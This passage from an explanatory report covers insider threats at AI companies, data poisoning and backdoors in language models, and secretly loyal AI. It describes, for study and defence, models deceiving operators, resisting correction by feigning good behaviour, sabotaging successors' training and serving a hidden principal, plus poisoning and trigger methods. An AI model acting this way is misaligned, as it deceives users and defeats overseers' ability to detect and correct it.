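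n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² ≈ 39,000

answers from the old version and as many from the new one. A research group could afford that. But it would have to think of the right question and have collected the old answers before the change, since the provider may no longer offer the old version.

### The effect of scale

Now suppose a billion people ask that chatbot which candidate to support, and one in ten follows its recommendation. The one-point bias changes the choices of

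1,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1,000,000 people

If the same billion people were spread evenly over a hundred services and only one had the bias, the bias would change the choices of 10,000 people. The employee does the same work in either case, and each user of a biased service is equally likely to be affected, so the hundredfold difference comes from the market's structure.

A market with many providers could have many biased employees, but if each pushed towards a randomly chosen candidate, most of their effects on the election result would cancel out. Suppose a hundred services each leaned by one point, and each changed 10,000 choices. They would change a million choices in total, but the typical net effect grows with the square root of the number of services, so it would be about √100 × 10,000 = 100,000 votes. This is a tenth of the effect of one biased service with a billion users.

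This cancellation depends on the biases being independent. Providers that draw on the same encyclopedia, or train their models on one another's answers, may all lean the same way. Cancellation also helps only when the effects of opposite errors offset each other, as opposing votes do. A patient who gets dangerous medical advice from one chatbot is no better off because another errs in the opposite direction.

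## Insiders: what staff can reach, and what some have done

The harm that insiders could do depends largely on their access, which differs among researchers, support staff, data-labelling contractors and the engineers who keep the servers running. Someone who wants to edit a chatbot's system prompt, for example, needs access to one file and a way around review.

### What each kind of access allows

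Many employees at an AI developer can query its internal models much as a customer would, including some models that may not be public yet. Delaney and colleagues treat this access as an advantage for a malicious insider only to the extent that the internal model is more helpful than public ones, as a helpful-only version often would be.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in spring 2026 a few Anthropic contractors, employed by data-labelling companies, exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. They then used models outside their assigned work, including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes, but the route had been open for several weeks. Nobody took model weights or reached customer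 data. The newsletter attacksurfaceai, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, describes an unauthorised group that reached Mythos Preview through a contractor on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. This may be the same episode.

Permission to train a model further is more powerful. An insider could use it to train a private copy to stop refusing requests, or to change a model that customers will later use. Someone who can edit the training data could do similar damage at an earlier stage. Delaney and colleagues list several targets for sabotage, including the data that one model generates to train the next and the automated graders that score a model's answers. Because developers use current models to help build new ones, a fault introduced this way could spread to later models and get worse.

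An insider who copies a model's weights takes the model out of the provider's control, because the provider can't filter or log the thief's requests or close the account. The thief needs chips to run the model, but *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, puts the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The main obstacle is that a frontier model's weights can fill a terabyte or more, so copying them creates a lot of unusual network traffic. The model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, is small enough for an engineer to memorise.

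Customers' conversations are also easy to take in small amounts. Some employees need to read them to investigate abuse or fix faults, and one of these employees might look up a former partner, a journalist or the opposing law firm in a lawsuit. Reading one conversation moves almost no data, so it wouldn't set off an alarm triggered by large transfers. An insider who controls deployment can also do harm without taking anything, as somebody at xAI did by changing Grok's prompt.

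### Why insiders turn

Delaney and colleagues mention that insiders may act out of personal grievance or ideology, or to commit espionage or sabotage for a foreign state. Outsiders may also try to use insiders. RAND's list of ways to steal model weights includes bribing employees, extorting them, and getting a candidate hired at the company.

A background check before hiring can catch only some of these people. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, which applies the study of human insiders to AI, Martin and Mercer (2025) note that most known insiders turned after they joined, rather than infiltrating deliberately. A gambling debt, a missed promotion or an approach from an intelligence service can come years after the check.

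RAND recommends that companies that want protection from insiders screen everyone with access to the weights every six months. Colleagues may notice trouble sooner. RAND cites a US defence department report on employees convicted of taking data out of their organisations. In almost 40% of those cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank possible work on AI security. Vetting people with access to sensitive AI capabilities was on the list but did not rank among the ten most important items. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of an industry task force on protecting AI from states, argues that US security clearances take too long for AI companies, many of whose technical staff are foreign citizens. Thiergart wants new checks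 that foreign citizens could pass, because excluding them would deprive the companies of engineers they can't replace.

### Cases that became public

The AI case that has gone furthest in court is against Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) reported his arrest that March on four counts of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors said he had taken more than 500 confidential files while secretly working with two companies in China. According to the indictment, he pasted material into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. In 2023 he also founded a company in China to train large AI models. Prosecutors cited documents describing plans to reproduce and upgrade Google's computing platform.

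In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Judge Vince Chhabria later set aside the espionage convictions because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

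The seven theft convictions stood. On 1 September 2026 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reports a fine of $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500. Each theft count carried up to ten years, so the sentence may do little to deter an engineer who expects to earn millions from a rival company.

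In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had admitted stealing trade secrets about Grok to take to OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI too. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026, and xAI tried again with new allegations about how OpenAI had recruited the engineer. Lin found that these described "routine" parts of hiring, such as asking about past projects, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. On 15 June she dismissed the suit for good. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced the engineer to reveal anything, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. The ruling did not settle what the engineer took.

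In the most recent case, on 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a conference room television. According to AP's summary of the criminal complaint, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, office cameras had recorded one engineer near the room about half a dozen times that month, although he had no authority to enter it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which filmed him checking behind the television. He also allegedly left a bag elsewhere in the building containing his wallet, his identification and a second recorder.

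Executives used the room to discuss product plans, research and dealings with governments, according to the complaint as described in Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). OpenAI fired the engineer, who had worked there since July 2025, and federal agents arrested him on 9 October. The charge, intercepting oral communications, carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to Vesti (2026), a Russian news site citing CNBC. The complaint contains no explanation of why he might have wanted the recordings. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

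A proven case of insider spying on users comes from an older platform, Twitter. In August 2022 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former manager there, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. He had looked up private details of accounts that criticised the kingdom, and had received a luxury watch and at least $300,000. A judge sentenced him that December to three and a half years in prison. Prosecutors also charged a Twitter engineer with looking up more than 6,000 accounts, but he had already left for Saudi Arabia. The two mainly had access to details such as email addresses and phone numbers, but an insider at a chatbot company might be able to read what a dissident had asked about asylum law or a medical problem.

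Weights have leaked as well. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cites Meta's first Llama model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both leaks seem to have come from people outside the company who had been given copies by the developer.

Most known AI cases, then, concern secrets. Accusations of tampering with a model are less common, though the changes to Grok's prompt are not the only example. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model, and it later sued him. The small number of such cases is only weak evidence that tampering is rare, because a sabotaged model may just look faulty and its developer may prefer to fix it quietly. Theft is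 more likely to become public, since stolen files turn up in personal accounts and the victim has a business reason to sue.

Secrets may also be the easiest thing to steal. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to the research ideas that make models better. Such an idea may fit in a few lines of code, and a spy could pick it up from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, which limits on file transfers do not prevent. The paper mainly recommends compartmentalisation, where each researcher sees only the parts of a project that they need. This hinders research, because people in the field make progress by discussing one another's results.

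### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts on how to protect a model's weights and sorted their advice into five security levels (SL1 to SL5). A company reaches a level when its defences would probably stop the attackers listed for that level. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it adds against insiders |
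|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Basic access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | More logging, but insiders are still outside its scope |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | An insider-threat programme, few people with access, joint approval |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Occasional integrity tests of staff |
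| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters the data centre |

RAND calls insiders one of the biggest remaining risks for a company at SL2. At SL3, even authorised staff can't open the weights file directly. They can use software that the security team has judged hard to abuse, a server that limits how much data comes out, or a room with no connection to the outside. RAND would allow at most 100 people to use the server, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to copy the weights.

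The limit on output is meant to make theft too slow to be worthwhile. RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to take a one-terabyte model. But a compressed or partial copy may still work well, so RAND advises companies to assume the useful part is no more than a tenth of the full size. One person could then take it in about eight years, and 50 people who pooled their quotas could do it in two months.

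Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company limits access to a few dozen people at most. Others thought this unnecessary, unworkable or not worth the harm to research. The experts also disagreed about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and others considered both ineffective and disruptive. RAND's levels cover only the theft of weights, so a provider could in principle reach SL5 while hundreds of its employees were able to read customers' conversations.

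RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5. Estimates of how close the leading developers have come to the lower levels are mostly guesswork. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most of them were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. In 2026 attacksurfaceai put them at roughly SL3. Outsiders have little evidence to check these estimates against, and that may be partly unavoidable. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies report their insider defences to regulators in confidence, because a public description could help a malicious employee.

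Anthropic has said more than most AI companies about the limits of its protection against insiders. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard it then applied to its most capable models. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It still covered "basic" insider risk, defined as risk from people without access to the systems that process the weights. The insiders best placed to steal a model therefore fell outside the standard. In its February 2026 risk report, as quoted by Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic conceded that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

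A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, argues that the company falls short even of the narrower standard, in which it promises protection against corporate espionage teams, because it rents its computers and its weights can be no safer than the cloud companies make them. The argument applies to any developer that rents its computers. A technician at the cloud company may also count as an insider without appearing on the developer's list of people with access.

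### The number of people with access

Suppose that n people have access to the weights, and that each of them goes bad in a given year with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nobody knows p for AI companies. If it is 0.1%, or one person in a thousand each year, the chance of at least one case in a year is 63% at a company where 1,000 people have access and 5% where 50 do. For the 20 people RAND would allow to copy the weights, it is 2%. Over five years, the chance for 50 people rises to 22%.

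Real employees aren't independent of one another. A round of layoffs or an unpopular military contract might turn several against the company at once, and an intelligence service would look for the person who is easiest to recruit. The formula is still a useful guide to the effect of cutting access, which a company can do more reliably than it can judge its employees' characters.

SL3 requires at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code. Under such a two-person rule, a lone insider has to deceive a colleague or recruit one. With the same assumptions as before, the chance that at least two people go bad in the same year is

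1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

For 50 people this comes to about 0.12%, a fortieth of the chance that at least one does. For 1,000 people it is 26%, so the rule gives much better protection when few people have access. Two dishonest people would also have to find each other, which is dangerous when almost everyone else is honest.

Careless approval may be a bigger problem than conspiracy. If approvers accept one harmful request in ten, the chance that a lone insider among the 50 succeeds in a given year is about 0.5%, four times the chance that two of them have gone bad. RAND also warns against any way to bypass the second approval, such as an option to force a change through.

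The two-person rule fails when both people answer to the executive who gives the order. Take two particular engineers who must both approve. If they go bad independently, the chance that both do so in a year is p², or one in a million. Now suppose instead that their boss goes bad with probability p, and that each engineer would obey a harmful order 90% of the time. The chance becomes

p × 0.9² = 0.081%

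which is about 800 times higher. An executive who can reassign or dismiss people can also replace an engineer who refuses, and that pushes the figure towards p itself. At SL3, RAND wants several people to approve each copy of the full weights, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. That helps against a chief executive only if the head of security can refuse and keep the job.

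Anthropic's policy now addresses this problem, at least as advice to others. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the February 2026 version recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders, including chief executives, and reach security level SL4.

### AI agents with insiders' access

AI agents, models that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, increasingly hold the same permissions as the staff they work for, which may let them edit code, start training runs or read internal files. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* points out that most US government rules on insider threats define an insider as a person, so their vetting and monitoring may not cover an agent with the same access. Martin and Mercer note that AI systems don't take out grievances on a manager, but they expect some distinctions among human insiders, such as how far an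 outsider directs them, to apply to AI too. A bigger difference from human staff is that all copies of a model share the same weights, so a flaw or hidden instruction that makes one copy misuse its access could affect them all. For the same reason, a second copy is a poor choice to approve the first one's actions. If agents did the work of both engineers in the two-person rule, an executive might not need anyone else's consent.

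## Backdoors and secret loyalties: how hidden behaviour gets into a model

Users quickly noticed the changes to Grok's prompt because ordinary conversations went wrong. A backdoor, by contrast, stays hidden until a particular signal, called a trigger, appears. Someone who plants one can therefore deploy a model that passes its tests and make it misbehave later.

### What counts as a backdoor

Take a clean model M and a rule V that checks each input x for the trigger. V(x) is 1 if the trigger is there and 0 if it isn't. A backdoored model M′ then behaves like this:

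M′(x) = M(x) when V(x) = 0

M′(x) = r when V(x) = 1

Here r is the response that the attacker chose, such as a program with a security hole in it.

Real models fit this definition only roughly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) measures the fit with two error rates: ε₁ is the share of triggered inputs on which the model fails to misbehave, and ε₀ is the share of ordinary inputs on which it misbehaves. An attacker needs both to be low. A model that misbehaves on every input has an ε₁ of zero, but anyone who tested it would notice. Even a small ε₀ matters for a large provider. If a coding model received a million ordinary requests a day and had an ε₀ of 0.01%, it would produce 100 faulty programs daily without any trigger.

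The simplest trigger is a fixed string of odd characters, which a provider can block once it knows the string. A trigger can also be a rule that many inputs satisfy, such as a writing style or a type of sentence. Blocking inputs is then much less useful, because the attacker can write new ones that satisfy the rule. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that harmless-looking context, such as the current year in a system prompt, can also be a trigger.

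### Where hidden behaviour can enter

Most research concerns data poisoning, in which an attacker places chosen examples in the training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. People with access to a developer's systems can also use other methods.

| Entry point | Inside access needed? | Main difficulty for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | No | Filters may discard the text, and later training may weaken its effect |
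| Post-training data | Usually | Colleagues may read the examples |
| Random numbers used in training | Yes | The proofs that this works cover two simple kinds of model, and whether it works for others is an open question |
| The weights, after training | Yes | Comparison with a saved copy exposes the change |

Pre-training text comes largely from the public web, so anyone who can publish a web page might contribute to it. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek used those repositories to train its R1 model, and users could then get around the model's safeguards. But outsiders who try this approach, which Banerjee and Aarne call "spray and pray", can't control whether a developer selects their text or whether it has the effect they want.

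Post-training uses less data than pre-training, and most of it is private, but outsiders could still tamper with it. Developers train models on users' ratings, so a coordinated group could rate bad answers highly. An attacker might also get hired as one of the outside contractors who write examples. An insider, however, can study the developer's filters first and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check this data less carefully than web text, because they expect attacks to come from the web.

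Reading the training examples may not reveal hidden behaviour. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which researchers trained models on text after removing every overt reference to the United Kingdom. The models, including GPT-4.1, still came to favour the UK. An AI judge told exactly how the attack worked could not filter out the poisoned examples, and the researchers couldn't identify what in the text carried the preference. Other work cited by Banerjee and Aarne found that a model can acquire a backdoor even when neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appears in its training data, because it infers both from related examples.

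Somebody with access to deployment could, without any poisoning, replace the approved weights with those of another model. Crude edits, such as adding random noise to the weights, make a model visibly worse, but a well-made substitute may show no such decline. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend checksums, which are short codes computed from the weights that change if anyone alters the file. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) suggests that frontier companies probably do not yet reliably prevent such swaps. Where that is true, even a thorough audit of the approved model gives little protection, because customers may be using a different one.

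### The 250-document study

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. One earlier experiment used 0.1%. If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage, large models are fairly safe, because developers train them on so much text that an outsider could not plausibly supply even a tiny share of it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights). Each model's training data contained about 20 tokens of clean text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. The team also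 trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much clean text. It trained three models for each set-up, 72 in total.

The hidden behaviour was harmless gibberish, which the model was supposed to produce when the trigger phrase appeared. The team chose it because they could measure it during pre-training, whereas behaviours such as writing insecure code usually show up reliably only after further training. They measured perplexity, which is high when a sequence of words is improbable. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably worse text.

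With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the results.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

This is 0.0035% of the training text of the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of that of the 13-billion-parameter model. If the attack had needed 0.1% of the text, it would have taken about 7,000 documents for the small model, 155,000 for the large one, and 6 million for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens. An attacker who needs a fixed number of documents faces no such increase, so a developer can't rely on the size of its dataset for protection.

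A likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution. Souly and colleagues also found that the attack needed more poisoned examples when they were concentrated in fewer training updates, which suggests that the number of updates containing poison matters too.

The team also planted a trigger in a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch its output from English to German. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the training data. The same was true in post-training, where a trigger made Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

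In its own account of the study, Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that an outside attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the dataset, rather than the number of documents, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

An insider with access to the data doesn't have that problem. The small number of poisoned documents matters to them mainly because it leaves so little for colleagues to find. If the clean documents in the largest run were as long as the poisoned ones, there were about 155 million of them. A reviewer who read 1,000 documents at random would have had about a 0.16% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

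However, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison changes during training as well as with the model's size, so the number an attacker needs isn't always 250 and probably depends on when the poisoned text appears in training.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

A backdoor planted early has to survive later training. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened theirs, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

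An earlier experiment suggested that some backdoors are hard to remove. In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour persisted through standard safety training. Adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it, sometimes only taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely. The researchers controlled the training directly, as an insider might, so the experiment did not show whether an outsider could implant such a backdoor by poisoning web text.

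Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since shown that this is possible with a far more dangerous behaviour than gibberish. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of them poisoned, and then post-trained them on clean data as agents that carry out tasks on a user's computer. The poisoned data was meant to make the agent respond to the trigger by issuing a command that would download and run an attacker's program.

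They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request and counted the requests on which at least one attempt produced the command. The table gives the results at the 0.1% rate with the team's more effective type of poison.

| Model size | Trigger that occurs in the victim's own requests | Trigger the attacker must place in the agent's path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
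| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The more successful trigger was a folder name containing a particular company's name. Such a folder could easily appear on that company's machines, so an attacker would not have to send the agent anything. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did about as well as clean models on tests of ability.

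Clean post-training didn't remove the backdoor. The model couldn't act on the trigger until it learned the format of a conversation in the first stage, and the two later stages hardly changed the backdoor's success rate.

At 0.1%, the poison came to 100 million tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 used in the 250-document attack. But the largest model still produced the command on some requests when Hu and colleagues cut the rate to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the 250-document attack. A small amount of poison can therefore plant a dangerous behaviour, though much less reliably than a large amount.

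Larger models were more vulnerable in these tests, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that larger models kept less of the effect after post-training. It tested text posted in public discussions that made models favour one thing over another. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The difference may come from the kind of behaviour. A general preference can affect all sorts of answers, so ordinary post-training has many chances to correct it, whereas behaviour that depends on a trigger seldom appears because clean examples seldom contain the trigger. Neither study tested models close to frontier size, so it is unclear which trend applies to frontier models.

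### Backdoors that no inspection can find

These experiments do not show whether a sufficiently careful inspector could always find a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some models can contain backdoors that such an inspector could not find, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company hides a backdoor in the classifier, then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service. It tells them which minor details to change, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan.

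Formally, an honest training algorithm produces a classifier h, which answers 1 or −1. A dishonest trainer uses a different algorithm and gets a classifier h̃ together with a secret key. With the key, the trainer can take any input x and quickly find another input x′, very close to x, for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell h̃ from h with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem.

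The first theorem covers an inspector who can only send inputs and read the answers. If secure digital signatures exist, a trainer can put a backdoor in any classifier that this inspector can't detect. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier checks whether an input contains a valid signature, reverses its answer if so, and otherwise answers as before. Finding even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ would require forging a signature. Somebody who has seen several triggered inputs still can't make a new one.

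The second theorem covers an inspector who has everything, including the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It applies to two simple kinds of model that start from randomly chosen features. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For one kind of model, the proof assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard, which follows if certain problems about lattices (grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. For the other, a small neural network, it assumes that finding a faint pattern hidden in random data is hard.

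A customer of a hosted model, like the inspector in the first theorem, could not detect this type of backdoor through any amount of testing. However, the result concerns classifiers, and an engineer who could read the altered program might well spot the part that checks signatures. The second theorem is stronger, but Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether it extends to other common training methods. It does not prove that a chatbot can contain a backdoor that its own developer couldn't find.

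"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also examines ways to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. The customer could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a mathematical proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. This would work if the provider supplied only computing power, but it is much harder to arrange when the provider also decides how to train the model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Further training by the customer may fail, because signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to every input can disable a backdoor, but only if the customer knows roughly how much the attacker changes each input.

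Kaneko's paper, from October 2026, establishes that an attacker who can only poison data can't achieve this kind of secrecy. Suppose the attacker trains a model on a set S of examples, labelled according to whether they contain the trigger. Let B(M, x) be 1 if the backdoor in model M fires on input x. Then the function

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

predicts whether x contains the trigger, and it is wrong at most max(ε₀, ε₁) of the time. Planting the backdoor therefore amounts to learning the trigger rule from examples. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the model can't learn it either and the attack fails. If the model can learn it, so can a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used.

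Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both the attacker and the defender succeeded when the trigger depended on a simple secret, but neither did better than chance when the secret was cryptographically hard.

This is only partly reassuring, because the defender needs examples of the trigger and may have none if it is a phrase that only the attacker knows. The proof also does not cover attackers who control the random numbers or write to the weights directly. A provider's own engineers can do this, unlike someone who posts poisoned text on the web, so the backdoors that are hardest to find require inside access.

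### From backdoors to secret loyalties

An attacker who plants a backdoor has to decide in advance what the model will do, while one who creates a secret loyalty gives the model a goal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. This actor, which the paper calls the principal, might be a hostile government or an executive at the company that built the model.

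According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, a secretly loyal model needs abilities that a standard backdoor does not require. It has to identify its principal's interests, recognise when a task offers an opportunity to advance them, estimate the risk of detection, and find an action that suits the situation.

Secret loyalties vary along two dimensions, which *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* sets out. One is how wide a range of conditions activates the loyalty, and the other is how freely the model chooses its actions. Here is an example of each combination:

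| | Fixed action | Action chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Activates rarely** | Inserts one particular security flaw when a code phrase appears | Helps the principal in whatever way it can, but only after receiving a password |
| **Activates widely** | Recommends the principal's company whenever a user asks for a supplier | Looks for ways to help the principal in every task |

The example at the top left is an ordinary backdoor that happens to benefit somebody. The other three are harder to test for. The advice about suppliers might look like an honest opinion, and a model that chooses its own actions may never do the same thing twice. Forethought has also raised the possibility of secretly loyal military robots.

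In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, researchers trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 to encourage users towards extreme and harmful acts in favour of a particular politician, but only under narrow conditions.

### How a loyalty could pass to later models

A backdoor does harm only while the model that contains it is in use, but a secret loyalty might last longer because developers increasingly use current models to build new ones. Forethought's paper on data poisoning describes a hypothetical company where AI does nearly all the research. A secretly loyal model there could tamper with the next model's development to give it the same loyalty. Eventually all the company's models would serve one principal, and by then they might be capable enough to help that person seize power.

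An attacker with such ambitions probably has to rely on the compromised model passing its loyalty to later models because, as *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out, the model that someone compromises today is unlikely to be the one in use when the stakes are highest. This gives defenders an opportunity. Biased advice can take countless forms, but a model can pass on its loyalty only by interfering with training data, weights or some other part of the development process, which a company can watch closely.

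The loyalty also has to survive the rest of the model's training. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* considers an attacker who inserts the loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run. The last three months of legitimate training could erase it. To prevent this, the attacker would have to make the model resist correction, for instance by feigning good behaviour whenever somebody tries to train the loyalty away. The attacker could instead wait until the end of training, but companies keep updating their models after release, so later training may still erase the loyalty.

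How far a loyalty spreads depends heavily on how reliably each model passes it on. If every new model inherits it with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that it lasts for k generations is

qᵏ

If a loyalty has a 90% chance of passing from each model generation to the next, it has a 59% chance of lasting through five such transfers. If the chance per transfer is 50%, that falls to about 3%. The chance per transfer might rise as models become more capable, and an insider could plant the loyalty again after a failure. But more capable models might also help the people looking for it. The argument for inheritance is therefore more persuasive for an attacker who stays at the company than for one who gets a single chance.

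### Whether broad loyalty is feasible

All this assumes a model that serves its principal across many situations, even under pressure, which nobody has publicly demonstrated. The Qwen models had narrow loyalties, and Phantom Transfer produced only a preference for a country. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that the models of the time lacked the intelligence, independence and situational awareness to scheme for anybody. Models have improved quickly since then, so this judgement may be out of date. Forethought, which takes the danger very seriously, also expected poisoning to become catastrophic only with AI much more capable than the models of January 2026.

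There are also technical reasons for doubt. Teaching a model a general goal probably takes many more examples than teaching it a backdoor, which is a single link between a trigger and a response, so filters would have more to catch. Training can also have broader effects than intended. In one well-known experiment, models trained on insecure code became malicious in general, even saying that AI should enslave humans. If a secretly loyal model behaved like that, its principal would soon lose the use of it.

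A reader who commented on *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* thought the paper overstated the difficulty of instilling a secret loyalty. Language models can already describe the Chinese Communist Party, its aims and how a secret supporter would behave. In the reader's view, a short prompt telling a model to act as such a supporter would be enough to get the behaviour, and training would only have to tie it to some cue. The reader mentioned an experiment in which researchers trained a model on harmless biographical details about Adolf Hitler, without naming him, and the model then answered as Hitler in response to a particular signal.

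The post's author agreed that the model wouldn't need to learn who the principal was. But knowing how a loyal agent behaves doesn't make a model consistently pursue the principal's interests in situations unlike any in its training. How much more poisoned data that would take is an open question.

The reader's argument makes it plausible that a capable model could act as if it had a secret loyalty for the length of a conversation. It gives less reason to think the loyalty would last, because a loyalty that depends on a prompt disappears when someone edits the prompt. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that the loyalties built so far worked as intended, without unwanted side effects, but these were narrow and so are weak evidence about broad loyalties. The amount of data also matters much less for an insider who can train the model directly, since the data doesn't have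 to get past anyone else's filters. The insider's remaining problems are making the loyalty last and keeping it hidden.

### Models that favour their supervisor without tampering

Models sometimes favour a powerful person even when nobody has planted a hidden loyalty in them. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, November 2026) reports an experiment with eight models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The models advised a fictional company on its spending, and could see that its chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In some trials the company was on course to beat the target by $40,000, and in others to miss it by $30,000.

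Cutting research or marketing would raise operating income at once but might reduce later profits. The model had instructions to be objective and consider long-term value, and So and Imas changed only whom it reported to, which could be the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. There were 5,757 successful trials.

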